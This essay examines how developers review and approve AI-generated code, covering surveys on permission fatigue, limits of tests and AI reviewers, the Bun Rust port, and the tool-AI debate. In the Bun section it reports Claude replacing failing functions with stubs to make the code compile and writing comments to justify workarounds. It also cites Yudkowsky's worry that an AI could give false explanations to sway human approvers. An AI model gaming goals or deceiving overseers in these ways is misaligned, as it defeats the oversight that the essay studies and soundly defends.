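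The volume of code is part of the problem. Sixty-nine per cent of survey respondents agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with agent-generated code, 55 per cent found large or multi-file changes difficult to review, and 51 per cent found it hard to spot problems in code that looked plausible. Yet 52 per cent said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. These answers are compatible if careful review no longer means reading every line. Sixty-three per cent compared the output with the requirements, 56 per cent inspected diffs, and 53 per cent concentrated on understanding the approach behind a change.

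Only 21 per cent relied on another developer to review the agent's code. This fits the GitHub data, in which the developer who started the agent was often the only person to look at its work.

Developers were somewhat more likely to report approving code without fully understanding it if they found it more demanding to supervise agents while doing other tasks, found approval requests and other interruptions more demanding, or felt more pressure to keep up with others. These correlations are weak (between 0.21 and 0.24), and Wu and colleagues note that cause and effect could run either way. Overload may lead developers to approve code they don't understand, or approving such code for months may make their agents harder to supervise.

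The respondents were not a random sample. Wu and colleagues recruited 124 of them through social media and referrals, mostly on LinkedIn, and 79 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They offered six dollars for a valid response and discarded most of the responses, including 251 questionnaires completed in under 13 minutes. The main results pointed in the same direction in both groups. But all the answers are self-reports, and people in earlier studies tended to describe themselves as more careful than they had been.

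### Approving actions instead of code

An agent also asks for permission while it works, such as to run a command or read a file. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who reviewed code carefully were not noticeably more careful with these requests. Of the 105 who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61 per cent said they often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67 per cent of the others. That difference could easily be due to chance.

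Wu and colleagues asked about seven types of action, and one was enough to put a developer in this group. The share who often approved an action without close review ranged from 21 per cent for reading passwords or other sensitive files to 36 per cent for access to the internet or outside services. Quick approval can be reasonable for a routine request, so Wu and colleagues treat the answers as a description of habits, not a count of mistakes. Developers who inspected diffs were less likely to approve four of the riskier types of action, including destructive commands, without close review.

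Developers who knew about the dangers of agents did not review their actions more carefully. Seventy per cent of those who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43 per cent of those who knew of none. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues allowed for how often and how long people had used agents, which they did because heavy users might both hear of more incidents and approve more requests. The survey cannot show whether developers learned of the problems before or after they got into the habit of approving actions without close review.

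Long before coding agents, researchers found that people who repeatedly see the same kind of computer security warning, usually without consequences, gradually stop looking at it. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) found the same among developers who receive permission requests from agents. They interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115. About a third of the 107 who answered survey questions about permissions said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, but the requests kept looking alike: "So after that, I stopped caring."

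Salerno and colleagues also asked how people handled each request. Just under half (47.7 per cent) believed they read requests carefully, 33.6 per cent skimmed them, and 20.6 per cent approved by default. Most (76.6 per cent) said they checked more closely when an agent asked to write or delete something or gain more privileges, but one interviewee often approved requests without much thought when rushing to finish something.

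Salerno and colleagues cite a report that users of Claude Code approve 93 per cent of permission requests. Like the acceptance rate for suggestions, this figure is weak evidence of a problem, because a developer who reads every request will also approve nearly all of them if nearly all are harmless. An experiment by Yan, which Salerno and colleagues also cite, is better evidence. Its 113 participants supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions and explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far.

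Experienced users appear to replace some of these approvals with monitoring. According to Wu and colleagues, in Anthropic's data from millions of Claude Code sessions, published in February 2026, experienced users turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. A developer who works this way watches the agent and intervenes when something looks wrong, instead of judging each step in advance. This could be a better use of limited attention if she keeps watching.

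In Wu and colleagues' survey, 57 per cent said they watched the agent's output and intervened when necessary. The most common reason for intervening was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction (65 per cent), while 34 per cent had intervened because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. 20 per cent kept or checked a log of what their agents had done, so the others may have no record of an action they missed.

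## Can tests and automated reviewers replace reading the code?

Developers who no longer read every line can still check the code with a test suite, the tests that a project runs on each change, or with a second AI tool that comments on the pull request. Some of the practitioners whose posts Agarwal and colleagues collected think such checks can replace a human reader, but this is true only for some kinds of fault.

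### What 300 clean runs show

A passing test shows that the code gave the expected result for one input. Many passing tests can support a claim about how often the code fails if the runs are independent and the inputs are representative of what users will do.

Suppose the shop's reset function fails for an unknown share p of customers' requests. A randomly chosen request then succeeds with probability 1 − p, and n such requests all succeed with probability

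(1 − p)ⁿ

If p were 1 per cent, 300 random requests would all succeed with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9 per cent. A higher failure rate would make a clean result even less likely. Someone who sees 300 successes can therefore be about 95 per cent confident that the function fails for no more than 1 per cent of requests. To find the bound for any n, set (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and take natural logarithms, which gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

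p ≈ 3 ÷ n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the shop handles 10,000 resets a month, 300 clean runs are compatible with up to 100 failures a month. The developer would need 30,000 clean runs to bring the bound down to one failure in 10,000 resets.

She would also need a fair sample of inputs, such as 300 requests drawn at random from those customers have made. Resetting her own password 300 times would show little more than resetting it once, because the function does nearly the same thing each time. Developers usually write tests for the cases they have thought of, which is a good way to catch known mistakes but does not produce a random sample.

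### Inputs that no customer types

The unsafe database query that joins the visitor's email address to the command fails if the address contains an apostrophe. If one customer in 1,000 has such an address, a random sample of 300 requests will include no such address about 74 per cent of the time, and the function will then pass every run. The rule of three still holds, because the true failure rate, 0.1 per cent, is below its bound of 1 per cent.

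An attacker, however, chooses inputs deliberately. No customer has the address `' OR '1'='1`, so even 300,000 clean runs on real requests would not test the query against it. An attacker could therefore succeed every time even if the failure rate on ordinary requests is close to zero.

The bound also covers only failures that the test can detect. If the test checks whether the new password opens the account, a function whose tokens never expire will pass all 300 runs. Once somebody thinks of expiry, it is easy to write a test that requests a link, moves the computer's clock forward by a day, and checks that the site refuses the link. Tests can therefore replace reading for requirements that somebody has already named, but the developer whose whole prompt was "add a password reset" may not have named expiry.

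Some requirements are hard to test even when everyone knows them. Tokens from a weak random-number generator can look as random as tokens from a secure one, and running the function more times would not make the difference obvious. A reader who knows that tokens require a secure generator can see which one the code calls.

Specialised testing tools have a similar limit. Miri checks Rust programs for undefined behaviour, meaning operations whose result the language does not define, such as using memory the program has already freed. According to Rust's documentation, Miri checks only a particular execution of a particular use of the code, such as a test suite. If it finds a problem, the code is definitely faulty, but if it finds nothing, the programmer may just need to try more inputs.

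### When one model writes the code and the tests

A test is a second description of what the code should do, so it may expose a misunderstanding in the code if a colleague writes it from her own reading of the request. If one model writes both the code and the test, a single misunderstanding can make both wrong in the same way, and the faulty code then passes.

For instance, the developer might ask for reset links that "work once", meaning that nobody can use the same link twice. The assistant might take this to mean that only one link can be valid at a time. It writes code that cancels the old link whenever a customer requests a new one, and a test that requests two links and confirms that the first has stopped working. The test passes, but the latest link still works after the customer has used it, so a thief who finds the email can use it again.

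An assistant can also base the test on the code instead of the request. If its function answers an unknown address with "We have no customer with that address", a test based on the function will expect that reply. OWASP's checklist forbids such a reply because it reveals who is a customer. When a developer later corrects the reply, the test fails, and she may conclude that her correction was wrong.

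None of the studies described so far measured how often this happens. Researchers could measure it by having people write separate tests for the same requests and counting the programs that pass the model's tests but fail the human-written ones. Other evidence suggests such errors could easily go unnoticed. In the projects in Agarwal and colleagues' data that skipped reviews, developers merged most of the agents' changes to tests without human review.

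Asking another AI tool to check the tests may not solve the problem if both tools tend to make the same mistakes. Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026), in *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, note that AI reviewers often review code from the same provider's coding agent. Models can find some of their own errors, though. In the *Broken by Default* test, they recognised most of their own vulnerable code when asked to review it. A developer who does not want to read the code could also read just the tests. If none of the tests for the reset function covers an old link, she can notice the omission without understanding how the function works.

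### Bun: a million lines in eleven days

Bun, a program for running JavaScript outside a web browser, has more than 22 million downloads a month. Until 2026 most of it was written in Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory themselves, and memory mistakes caused many of its crashes. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes having Claude translate 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust in 11 days in May. Rust's compiler rejects many memory mistakes. Sumner, who created Bun, had an interest in the project looking like a success, because he works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used a version of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 that was not yet public.

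Before the full translation, he spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, had it write a guide from the discussion, and tried the process on three of the 1,448 files. Then up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once. Typically one copy wrote the code, two others looked for faults and a fourth applied the corrections. The reviewing copies saw the diff but not the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. One found code, already accepted by the compiler, that released a block of memory while another library was still using it.

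The port added 1,009,272 lines. Reading them all in 11 days would have meant reading more than a line a second, day and night. Sumner says he read a lot of the Rust beside the original Zig and checked whether the reviewing copies were catching discrepancies. He merged the change after the whole test suite had passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor and he had made sure the tests were running.

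Several features of the project made it reasonable to rely so heavily on tests. The old program defined the right behaviour, so nobody had to work out the requirements again. The tests were written in TypeScript and could run against either version, and because they had been built for the old one, Claude could not have fitted them to its translation. On one version of Linux, the suite contained 60,624 tests with almost 1.39 million checks, and Sumner reports that none were skipped or deleted. The translation also went file by file and kept the old structure, so people who knew the Zig code could find their way around the Rust. The shop's reset function, by contrast, has no older version to compare with, and any tests for it may come from the same prompt as the code.

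Even with these checks, Claude sometimes met a target without doing the work. When Sumner asked it to get the code to compile, it replaced functions that caused errors with stubs, placeholders that do not do the function's job. It also began writing long comments to justify workarounds. Sumner told the reviewing copies to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped a few hours later. A compiler will accept a stub, so successful compilation was a poor goal without tests of what the functions did.

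### Defects reported after the port

Sumner lists 19 known regressions, things that worked before the port but not after it, and says the team has fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, a line did necessary work inside an assertion, a check that programmers add to catch their own mistakes. Rust removes that kind of assertion from the version that users receive, so the work happened only in the developers' debug version.

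Another regression came from a placeholder value that cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, which some real projects exceeded. The lower limit exposed a counting error that Claude had copied from the Zig code. Comparing a new program with the old one cannot reveal a mistake that both share, unless something else makes it visible.

The 60,624 passing tests don't put an upper limit on Bun's failure rate, because they are not a random sample of what people do with it. If they were, the rule of three would put the rate below about one in 20,000.

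Outsiders also found problems soon after the merge. *Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026), a short summary published two days later, describes a GitHub issue that reported undefined behaviour in code that Rust treats as safe. One function could produce references to memory that was no longer valid, but only when used in certain ways. Rust programmers normally expect the compiler to prevent this unless they mark the code as "unsafe", which allows operations the compiler cannot check. A week after the merge, Bun's AI-generated *Rust codebase audit* (2026) counted 13,365 unsafe places in the code. Not all of these are defects, and many are calls to libraries in other languages, but a person or a tool has to check what the compiler cannot.

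The first official Rust version, 1.4, also contained many new features and, according to Bun, fixed more than 2,900 issues. The next version, 1.4.1, fixed 202 more. In the release notes, Bun describes at least 14 of these as regressions in 1.4.0. For example, web requests with a time limit of four seconds or less timed out early, and some addresses on private networks stopped working on Macs. Bun does not separate regressions caused by the port from those caused by the new features, so the port could have caused 19 regressions or considerably more.

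Bun 1.4.1 also fixed a security flaw. When a program sent a custom Host header, Bun checked the server's certificate against that header instead of the web address the program had asked for. One part of Node.js, the older program whose functions Bun imitates, behaved the same way, so a test comparing the two would have passed.

The last Zig version had faults too. Sumner counts 128 bugs in it that the Rust version fixes. Prisma, whose hosting service runs on Bun, ran the same memory-leak test on both versions. The Zig version's memory use exceeded the test's 900 MiB limit after about 96 repetitions and kept growing until the system stopped the process. The Rust version's memory use peaked at about 118 MiB over 4,096 repetitions.

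Claude Code has used the Rust version since June, and Sumner says that "barely anyone noticed". Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files in his own copy of Claude Code. If so many people use the port without trouble, it is probably reliable in ordinary use, but that does not show whether it resists deliberate attacks.

The Bun team used fuzzing before the port, in which a program feeds the software huge numbers of unusual inputs. It has since extended this to all the parts of Bun that read code and data files. After 100 billion runs, the new fuzzing had led to about 15 proposed fixes. Fuzzing tries inputs that nobody would think to write a test for, but it usually detects only crashes and similar failures. It can therefore miss a bug that doesn't cause a crash, such as checking a certificate against the wrong name.

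### Pull requests that only AI tools reviewed

Somebody has to specify the right result for a test. An AI reviewer can comment on code without being given one, so it looks more like a replacement for a human reader. Chowdhury and colleagues cite a 2025 industry report in which 80 per cent of pull requests in projects using AI review received no human comments. They examined 2,456 pull requests from public projects with AI-generated code. All had review comments, but none had a formal approval or rejection.

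| Who commented | Pull requests | Merged | Closed without merging | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only AI tools | 281 | 45.2% | 34.9% | 19.9% |
| Mostly AI tools | 117 | 63.2% | 14.5% | 22.2% |
| AI tools and people equally | 604 | 61.1% | 21.2% | 17.7% |
| Mostly people | 278 | 68.0% | 14.7% | 17.3% |
| Only people | 1,176 | 68.4% | 21.6% | 10.0% |

Chowdhury and colleagues conclude that AI tools cannot effectively replace human reviewers. The gap of 23 percentage points is too large to be chance, but it does not show that adding a human reviewer would have got more of the 281 pull requests merged. An AI tool can comment on every pull request automatically, whereas people choose which ones to review. A change that nobody in a project wanted might receive comments only from a tool and stay open until someone closed it. The lack of human interest would then explain both the missing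 human comments and the failure to merge.

The sample also affects the comparison. Chowdhury and colleagues left out pull requests that a person had formally approved or rejected, because no pull request with comments only from AI tools had reached that stage. They counted security scanners as AI reviewers, and GitHub's scanner alone had commented on 36 of the 98 AI-only pull requests that developers closed without merging. If a scanner comments only when it detects a possible flaw, the AI-only group will contain more pull requests with known problems. A lower merge rate could be a good result if the tools' comments led developers to drop bad code.

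Chowdhury and colleagues also looked for an explanation in the comments. They counted a comment as useful "signal" if it raised matters such as crashes, security, architecture or performance. They found these comments with keyword lists and checked the matches by hand. In 59 of the 98 closed pull requests, at most 30 per cent of the comments counted as signal. They take this to confirm that noisy comments contribute to abandonment, but they did not run the same analysis on the 127 AI-only pull requests that were merged, which may have received just as many unhelpful comments.

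### What happens when Copilot joins the review

In *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, Xu, Medappa and Tunc (2026) followed the same people over time, which makes for a better comparison. They compared 689 maintainers (people who review and merge changes in a project) who began using the Copilot reviewer after GitHub introduced it in February 2025 with 1,902 who did not. The monthly data ran from March 2024 to February 2026. They estimated how the first group's work changed relative to that of maintainers who had not yet started using the reviewer.

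Adopting Copilot increased the maintainers' workload. They reviewed about 10 per cent more pull requests, with about 14 per cent more comments on each. Pull requests from people jumped in the first month, then fell, eventually below the level in the comparison group. Those from automated accounts kept rising. Most of these accounts were older programs that follow fixed rules, for example to update a library, so the result is weak evidence about coding agents.

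People's pull requests were merged slightly faster if Copilot had reviewed them, with an open one about 4 per cent more likely to be merged at any given moment. Pull requests from automated accounts were 21.5 per cent less likely to be merged if Copilot had reviewed them. In a separate analysis of all pull requests, the advantage associated with Copilot's reviews was about 16 per cent for a change of average size and shrank by about 2 per cent with every doubling of the lines added. Xu and colleagues conclude that larger changes still need considerable human attention.

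Maintainers chose whether to use Copilot, and those who expected a busy period may have been more likely to start using it. The comparison over time reduces this problem but cannot remove it. Xu and colleagues found that using an AI reviewer can coincide with more work and faster merging. They did not measure how many faults reached the code before and after maintainers began using Copilot for reviews, so their study does not show whether an AI reviewer catches what a human reader would have caught.

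### How developers respond to AI comments

In *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026), Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues collected 54,713 review comments that Copilot, Cursor and Codex had left in 341 popular Python projects, and checked whether somebody had marked each one as resolved. Overall, 71 per cent had been marked as resolved, with 72.9 per cent for Copilot, 67.2 per cent for Cursor and 54.8 per cent for Codex.

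These figures look far better than those of an earlier study that Chowdhury and colleagues cite, in which developers acted on only 0.9 to 19.2 per cent of AI reviewers' comments, compared with 60 per cent of those from human reviewers. But the two measures differ, since developers can mark a comment as resolved without acting on it, either because they disagree or to clear the list before merging. Cynthia and colleagues call resolution an imperfect proxy for usefulness.

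The rates also reflect what each tool comments on. Among the resolved comments, 88 per cent of Cursor's and nearly 89 per cent of Codex's concerned functional defects (missing or incorrect code). Only 18 per cent of Copilot's did, and about 20 per cent concerned documentation. A developer can accept a better description of a function in seconds, so Copilot's higher rate does not show that it finds more serious problems.

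Developers replied to only 1,056 of the 15,652 unresolved comments, or about 7 per cent. Cynthia and colleagues classified a sample of 470 comments that had received replies.

In 112 of the 470 cases, developers explained that the code was intentional. The tool was wrong in 67 and had overlooked an existing fix in another 12. But in 114, the developer had agreed with the comment or already acted on it without marking it as resolved. The rest included disagreements, postponed work and open questions.

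Experienced project members wrote 81 of the 112 replies that defended a deliberate choice. This is expected because they know reasons that do not appear in the code. It suggests a risk for developers who do not understand the code they are responsible for. They cannot tell whether an AI reviewer has found a real fault or misread a deliberate choice, particularly if an agent made that choice. They may then accept the reviewer's suggestion as readily as they accepted the original code.

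Comments with a ready-made replacement that a developer can apply with a click were useful in 75.5 per cent of cases by the study's measure, compared with 64.6 per cent for other comments. Including a replacement was the strongest predictor among the comments' features, although all the features together predicted what happened to a comment only slightly better than chance. The result shows that developers act more often when acting is easy. It is unknown whether they check the replacement before clicking.

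### Making the code cheaper to check

Better tools could help people check code without reading all of it, or read it faster. The simplest way to help is to make changes smaller. The reviewers Gonçalves and colleagues observed mostly read small changes in full, but split up or partly skipped larger ones. In Xu and colleagues' data, each doubling of the lines added made a pull request without a Copilot review about 7 per cent less likely to be merged at any given moment. After maintainers adopted Copilot, people's pull requests had about 34 per cent fewer files each.

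Reviewers who look at small changes separately can miss a fault that involves more than one of them. If one pull request adds a shop's order page and the next adds customer accounts, each may look complete even though neither checks that a customer is viewing her own order. Somebody still has to consider both changes together to catch this kind of fault.

Explanations can help if they connect the code to what the developer asked for. Some professionals in Khojah and colleagues' experiment checked the code against the prompt beside it. An assistant could also list each requirement in the prompt with the lines that meet it. If the developer asked for links that expire and the list showed no lines for that requirement, she would notice an omission that a diff does not show. But the list would include only requirements that she or the assistant had thought of, and the assistant might point to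 lines that do not do what it claims.

General explanations seem to help less. In Balepur and colleagues' experiment, students whose agent explained its edits still understood their code less well than students with a limited chatbot. Cynthia and colleagues found that review comments with an explanation were no more likely to be useful than the few without one. This is partly because most comments without an explanation concerned simple matters such as naming. Explanations that cited a rule, an example or a benefit did slightly better than other kinds.

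Other aids let the developer check what the code does as well as read it. Chowdhury and colleagues cite research in which TiCoder, a system that guides developers through a structured interaction, reduced their mental load and helped them evaluate AI-generated code. An editor can also run a function on an example and show each variable's value beside the line that sets it. If the example were the address o'brien@example.com, the developer would see a stray quotation mark in the middle of the finished database command, which is much easier to spot than the fault in the line that builds the command. However, she would still have to choose an address with an apostrophe for the error to appear.

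## Does approving code without understanding it still count as judgment?

A person usually still has to approve a change after tests and automated reviewers have checked it. Half of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey sometimes approve code they do not fully understand. Their approval lets the code into the project, but it counts as judgment only if they would have been less willing to approve the code had it been bad.

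This question also matters in AI safety, where one argument is that a system that only gives advice is safer than one that acts, because a person decides whether to follow the advice. The added safety depends on how well that person decides. Programmers make such decisions every day when they accept AI-generated code, so their habits are early evidence on whether this safeguard works.

### Advice and action

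The Singularity Institute, a research charity, hoped to make a very capable AI safe by giving it goals that are good for people. Karnofsky (2012), who helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, thought that even such an AI would be extremely dangerous, and accused the institute of neglecting a safer design, which he called "tool AI". His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. The driver can then follow that route, change the settings or ignore it.

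Karnofsky described a tool and an agent as two short sets of instructions that both begin by calculating which action would best achieve some aim. An agent then carries out that action, whereas a tool displays it with a summary of the likely results and the alternatives. He argued that if programmers can separate the calculation from what follows, they can always choose to build the tool. He expected a very capable AI in tool mode to be "far more safe" than an agent, since people could examine its reasoning and experiment before relying on it. He thought people could eventually skip particular steps of review, for example when an AI proposed ways of collecting data, once those steps had proved reliable.

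*Tools versus agents*, a post about Karnofsky's distinction, gives the example of an AI that is asked to prevent human suffering and returns two plans, one to kill everybody and one to cure all diseases. A person can easily choose between them, because each plan can be stated in a few words and one is monstrous. The shop's developer would find it much harder to choose between the safe and unsafe versions of the database query, which look almost the same and both find Anna's record.

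In *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, Eliezer Yudkowsky raised this problem with the example of an AI that recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer. People could ask why it would work, but they could not verify for themselves that the protein would fold as promised. Programmers might require the AI to recommend only plans that people can understand. But if the AI chooses its explanations for their effect on the listener, it might give a false one that leads people to do what it rates as good. Yudkowsky also asked what exactly people gain when a human "approves a suggestion", and admitted that he had not got far in stating it precisely.

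In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern is more pessimistic about the human check. A subtly dangerous answer can slip past someone who checks every result, and the AI's summary may leave out the most important drawback. People also check less as they come to trust a tool. Gwern expects economic pressure to remove the human check, because the slowest step limits the speed of any process. If a developer spends an hour prompting and waiting and another hour reviewing, an assistant that writes code instantly can save her only the first hour, so any further saving has to come from the review.

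Gwern uses "advanced chess", in which people play with a computer's help, as an example of where this can lead. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mainly picked among moves the program suggested, and from about 2007 human mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square, increasingly decided games. Programming does not seem to have reached that stage, since people who know what to look for still remove flaws that assistants leave in.

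Code suggestions also turn from advice into action as soon as the developer runs them. A driver using Google Maps can reconsider at every junction, but a developer approves the reset function once, and it then handles thousands of requests without further approval. In *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a discussion thread about the argument, one reader mocked tool AI by imagining a screen that prompts the user to press Enter to achieve peace. A developer can refuse a suggestion instead of pressing Tab, but this protects the shop only if she can tell when to refuse.

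### When an approval carries information

Yudkowsky's question has a fairly precise answer if it is only about evidence. An approval is evidence that code is sound only if reviewers are less likely to approve flawed code than sound code.

Suppose an assistant writes 1,000 changes for the shop, and 200 of them (20 per cent) contain a flaw. The developer approves 760 (95 per cent) of the 800 sound changes. These numbers are invented. The table shows what happens if she approves different shares of the flawed changes.

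| Share of flawed changes she approves | Flawed changes approved | All changes approved | Flawed share of approved changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40 | 800 | 5% |
| 70% | 140 | 900 | 15.6% |
| 95% | 190 | 950 | 20% |

If a reviewer approves 950 of 1,000 changes, including 95 per cent of the flawed ones, an approved change is exactly as likely to be flawed as one that nobody has looked at. Her approval then gives no information about whether a change is flawed, even though she rejected 50 changes and may have spent hours on the work.

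The calculation is simpler with odds. Before review there are 200 flawed changes for every 800 sound ones, so the odds that a change is flawed are 0.25. An approval multiplies them:

odds after approval = odds before × (share of flawed changes approved ÷ share of sound changes approved)

If she approves 70 per cent of the flawed changes, the odds become 0.25 × (0.70 ÷ 0.95) = 0.184, a probability of 15.6 per cent. If she approves flawed and sound changes equally often, the fraction is 1 and the odds stay at 0.25.

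The overall approval rate therefore shows very little about the quality of review. A developer who approves 90 per cent of all changes and one who approves 95 per cent would look alike in a log, but in the table only one of them removes any of the risk. Strictness alone does not help either. Someone who approved half of the sound changes and half of the flawed ones would discard half the work, and 20 per cent of the rest would still be flawed.

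An approval given without checking can do harm if others treat it as evidence. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which one AI agent links a small change to the wrong entry in a project's list of known problems, and a developer approves the link without checking it. A second agent then writes a misleading summary of the change, and a third assigns reviewers with the wrong expertise.

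The test covers a person's approvals over many changes, so it can't assess a single approval. It also requires knowing which changes were flawed, and nobody knows this completely outside experiments with planted errors. Passing it is not enough for judgment, because an automated scanner can pass it too. But a person whose approvals fail it has not judged the code in a way others could rely on, however hard she thought about it.

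### Four grounds for approving

A developer may approve a change because she understands it, because she has seen it work, because the assistant has usually been right, or for no reason connected with the code. These grounds protect against different flaws.

| Ground for approving | What it can catch in this change | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Faulty logic, missing safeguards, changes that do not fit the rest of the program | Small slips, and requirements she has never heard of |
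| Observed behaviour | Faults that show up with the inputs she tries | Faults that appear only under attack or much later |
| The tool's track record | Nothing | Any flaw in this change |
| None | Nothing | Any flaw in this change |

Understanding the code is the only one of these grounds that lets a developer notice a missing safeguard before anything goes wrong, although she also has to know that the safeguard is needed. Understanding comes in degrees. In the comprehension experiments, people who accepted generated code usually knew it less well than people who wrote their own, but they were far from ignorant of it.

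Checking how code behaves can make a developer's approval informative and still miss the most dangerous flaws. Suppose that 160 of the 200 flawed changes fail visibly when she tries them, and the other 40 have hidden flaws, such as a token that never expires. She approves 16 of the visible failures (10 per cent) and 38 of the changes with hidden flaws (95 per cent, the same rate as for sound code). Of the 814 changes she approves, 54 (6.6 per cent) are flawed, compared with 20 per cent before the review. But changes with hidden flaws make up 4.7 per cent of those she approves, up from 4 per cent before the review, because she rejected most of the visible failures but only two of these.

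The reliability of an AI assistant affects how likely a change is to be flawed before the developer reviews it. Suppose a developer has to review an assistant's changes carefully to keep flaws to 5 per cent of the code she approves. If a better model is released and only 5 per cent of its changes are flawed, she can approve everything unread and get the same result. Her approval then contributes nothing to that result. She has judged the assistant, perhaps well, but not the individual changes.

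A good record can also mislead. If nobody discovers that the reset tokens do not expire, that function still counts as a success. The record may also come from easier work than the task at hand. Karnofsky's proposal to skip review steps that have proved themselves has both problems, unless somebody keeps inspecting a sample of the work closely enough to find hidden flaws.

Approving code without any reason to think it works does not change the odds that it does. Approval may still be sensible for a weekend project whose failure would hurt nobody else. The developer has then judged the stakes but formed no opinion of the code.

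### Compilers and libraries

The strongest objection to all this is that developers have never understood most of the code they run. A compiler translates their programs into machine instructions that hardly anyone reads. The shop's reset function calls encryption and email libraries that the developer has never opened. If running unread code is a failure of judgment, programmers have been failing for decades, and most software works anyway. Writing about automation in general, Yudkowsky makes the related point that computers reallocate memory and cars adjust their fuel mixture without human advice, because getting that advice would take more effort than it was worth.

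One reply is that a compiler has a specification. The language definition specifies what each statement must do, so a user can show that a compiler is wrong. The developer has also judged the source code, which she wrote or can at least read, and relies on the compiler to preserve its meaning. A prompt such as "add a password reset", by contrast, does not determine how long a token stays valid, how the site responds to an unknown email address, or where the link gets its web address. The assistant makes those choices, and another assistant might make others that fit the prompt equally well.

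The usual justification for using a library without understanding its code is that many people run it and somebody maintains it, so a fault found by one user may be fixed for everyone. A function that an assistant has just written has had no other users, and the assistant will not keep track of it or send out a warning if a fault is found later.

The reply about specifications holds for ordinary prompts but is weaker when somebody has defined the task precisely. When Claude translated Bun, it had the old version to follow, so the work was much closer to compiling a program than to writing a password reset from one sentence. Claude still made errors that a compiler should not make.

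The reply about libraries is less convincing. Many small libraries have few users and no reliable maintainer. Even wide use exposes only the faults that users notice, as the empty trust manager in Android apps showed. Generated code is not entirely new either, since the same few models can repeat a mistake in unrelated projects until their makers correct it.

The objection does show that approving code without understanding it can be reasonable. A developer who installs a well-known encryption library is probably making a better decision than one who writes her own. But the developer who installs the library relies on its reputation and has not judged its code. Her trust is reasonable partly because other people understood the library as they wrote and changed it. When a developer accepts generated code without reading it, perhaps nobody has ever understood it.

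### Code without a theory

Naur (1985), in *Programming as Theory Building*, argued that this kind of understanding is the main product of programming, and the program text is secondary. He called it a "theory", in the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's sense. Someone who has a theory can do certain things and also explain them, justify them and answer questions about them.

A programmer with the theory of a program can do three things that someone who has only read the documents can't. She can explain what each piece of the reset function does for people in the real world; for example, the time limit protects customers if someone else gets hold of their old emails. She can justify setting that limit to an hour rather than a day. And if the shop wants customers to reset passwords by text message, she can see how the new feature resembles the existing code and where it belongs.

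Naur's main example is a compiler that one group wrote and a second group wanted to extend for a slightly larger language. The second group had the annotated program text, long written discussions of the design, and personal advice from the first group. But several of its major proposals ignored facilities that the documents discussed at length, and instead added patches that would have ruined the compiler's simple structure. The first group spotted these cases at once and suggested solutions that fitted the existing design. Other programmers later took over the extended compiler without the first group's help. About ten years on, the original structure was still visible, but formless additions had made it ineffective.

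These patches might well have passed every test. Naur points out that programmers can usually make a change in many ways that all produce correct results, and that only someone who has the theory of the program can tell which ones fit it. Tests therefore cannot replace understanding when the flaw is a poor fit with the program, which does little harm at first but makes later changes harder.

Naur described a program as dead once the team that held its theory has broken up. A dead program may go on producing useful results, and its death shows only when somebody asks for a change and nobody can respond intelligently. Generated code that nobody understood would be dead from its first day. The comprehension debt that teams discover when they have to modify such code closely resembles what Naur described.

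Naur overstates his case in places. He calls it "strictly impossible" to rebuild a theory from documents alone, but then describes the process as costly and error-prone, which implies that people can do it to some extent. His evidence is a few cases from his own experience and that of people he knew. He also thought a theory exists only in human minds, and did not consider an assistant that answers questions about the code. Such an assistant can help a developer rebuild some understanding.

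Naur recommended discarding the text of a dead program and letting a new team solve the problem afresh. AI assistants have made it much easier to discard code and write it again. But Naur expected the new team to gain a theory of the program by solving the problem itself, and a team that only prompts for a second version will understand it no better than the first.

Approving a change doesn't require a full theory of the program. A tester who has never seen the code can reject a password reset page that sends no email, and that rejection is informative. Naur's argument applies most strongly when approvers are supposed to vouch for how a change fits the program, as many teams expect code reviewers to do.

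### Supervising a system that is usually right

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) examines what remains for people to do when machines run industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate the work because they consider the human operator unreliable, then leave the same operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Taking over requires more skill than usual, but skills fade without practice.

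Bainbridge's point about monitoring comes closest to describing the position of somebody approving generated code. Engineers install an automatic system because it does the job better than a person, then ask a person to check that it is doing the job well. The person cannot follow every decision in real time and can judge only whether the results seem "acceptable". If people use the computer because human judgment is not good enough, it is unclear on what basis they could accept or reject its decisions, so she called the monitor's job "an impossible task".

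Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of operators who had once run them by hand, skills that later operators would not have. Programming may face the same problem, since the developers who now supervise agents mostly learned by writing code themselves. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, engineers who used an assistant learned less about a new library. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs anyone to step in, may require the greatest investment in operator training.

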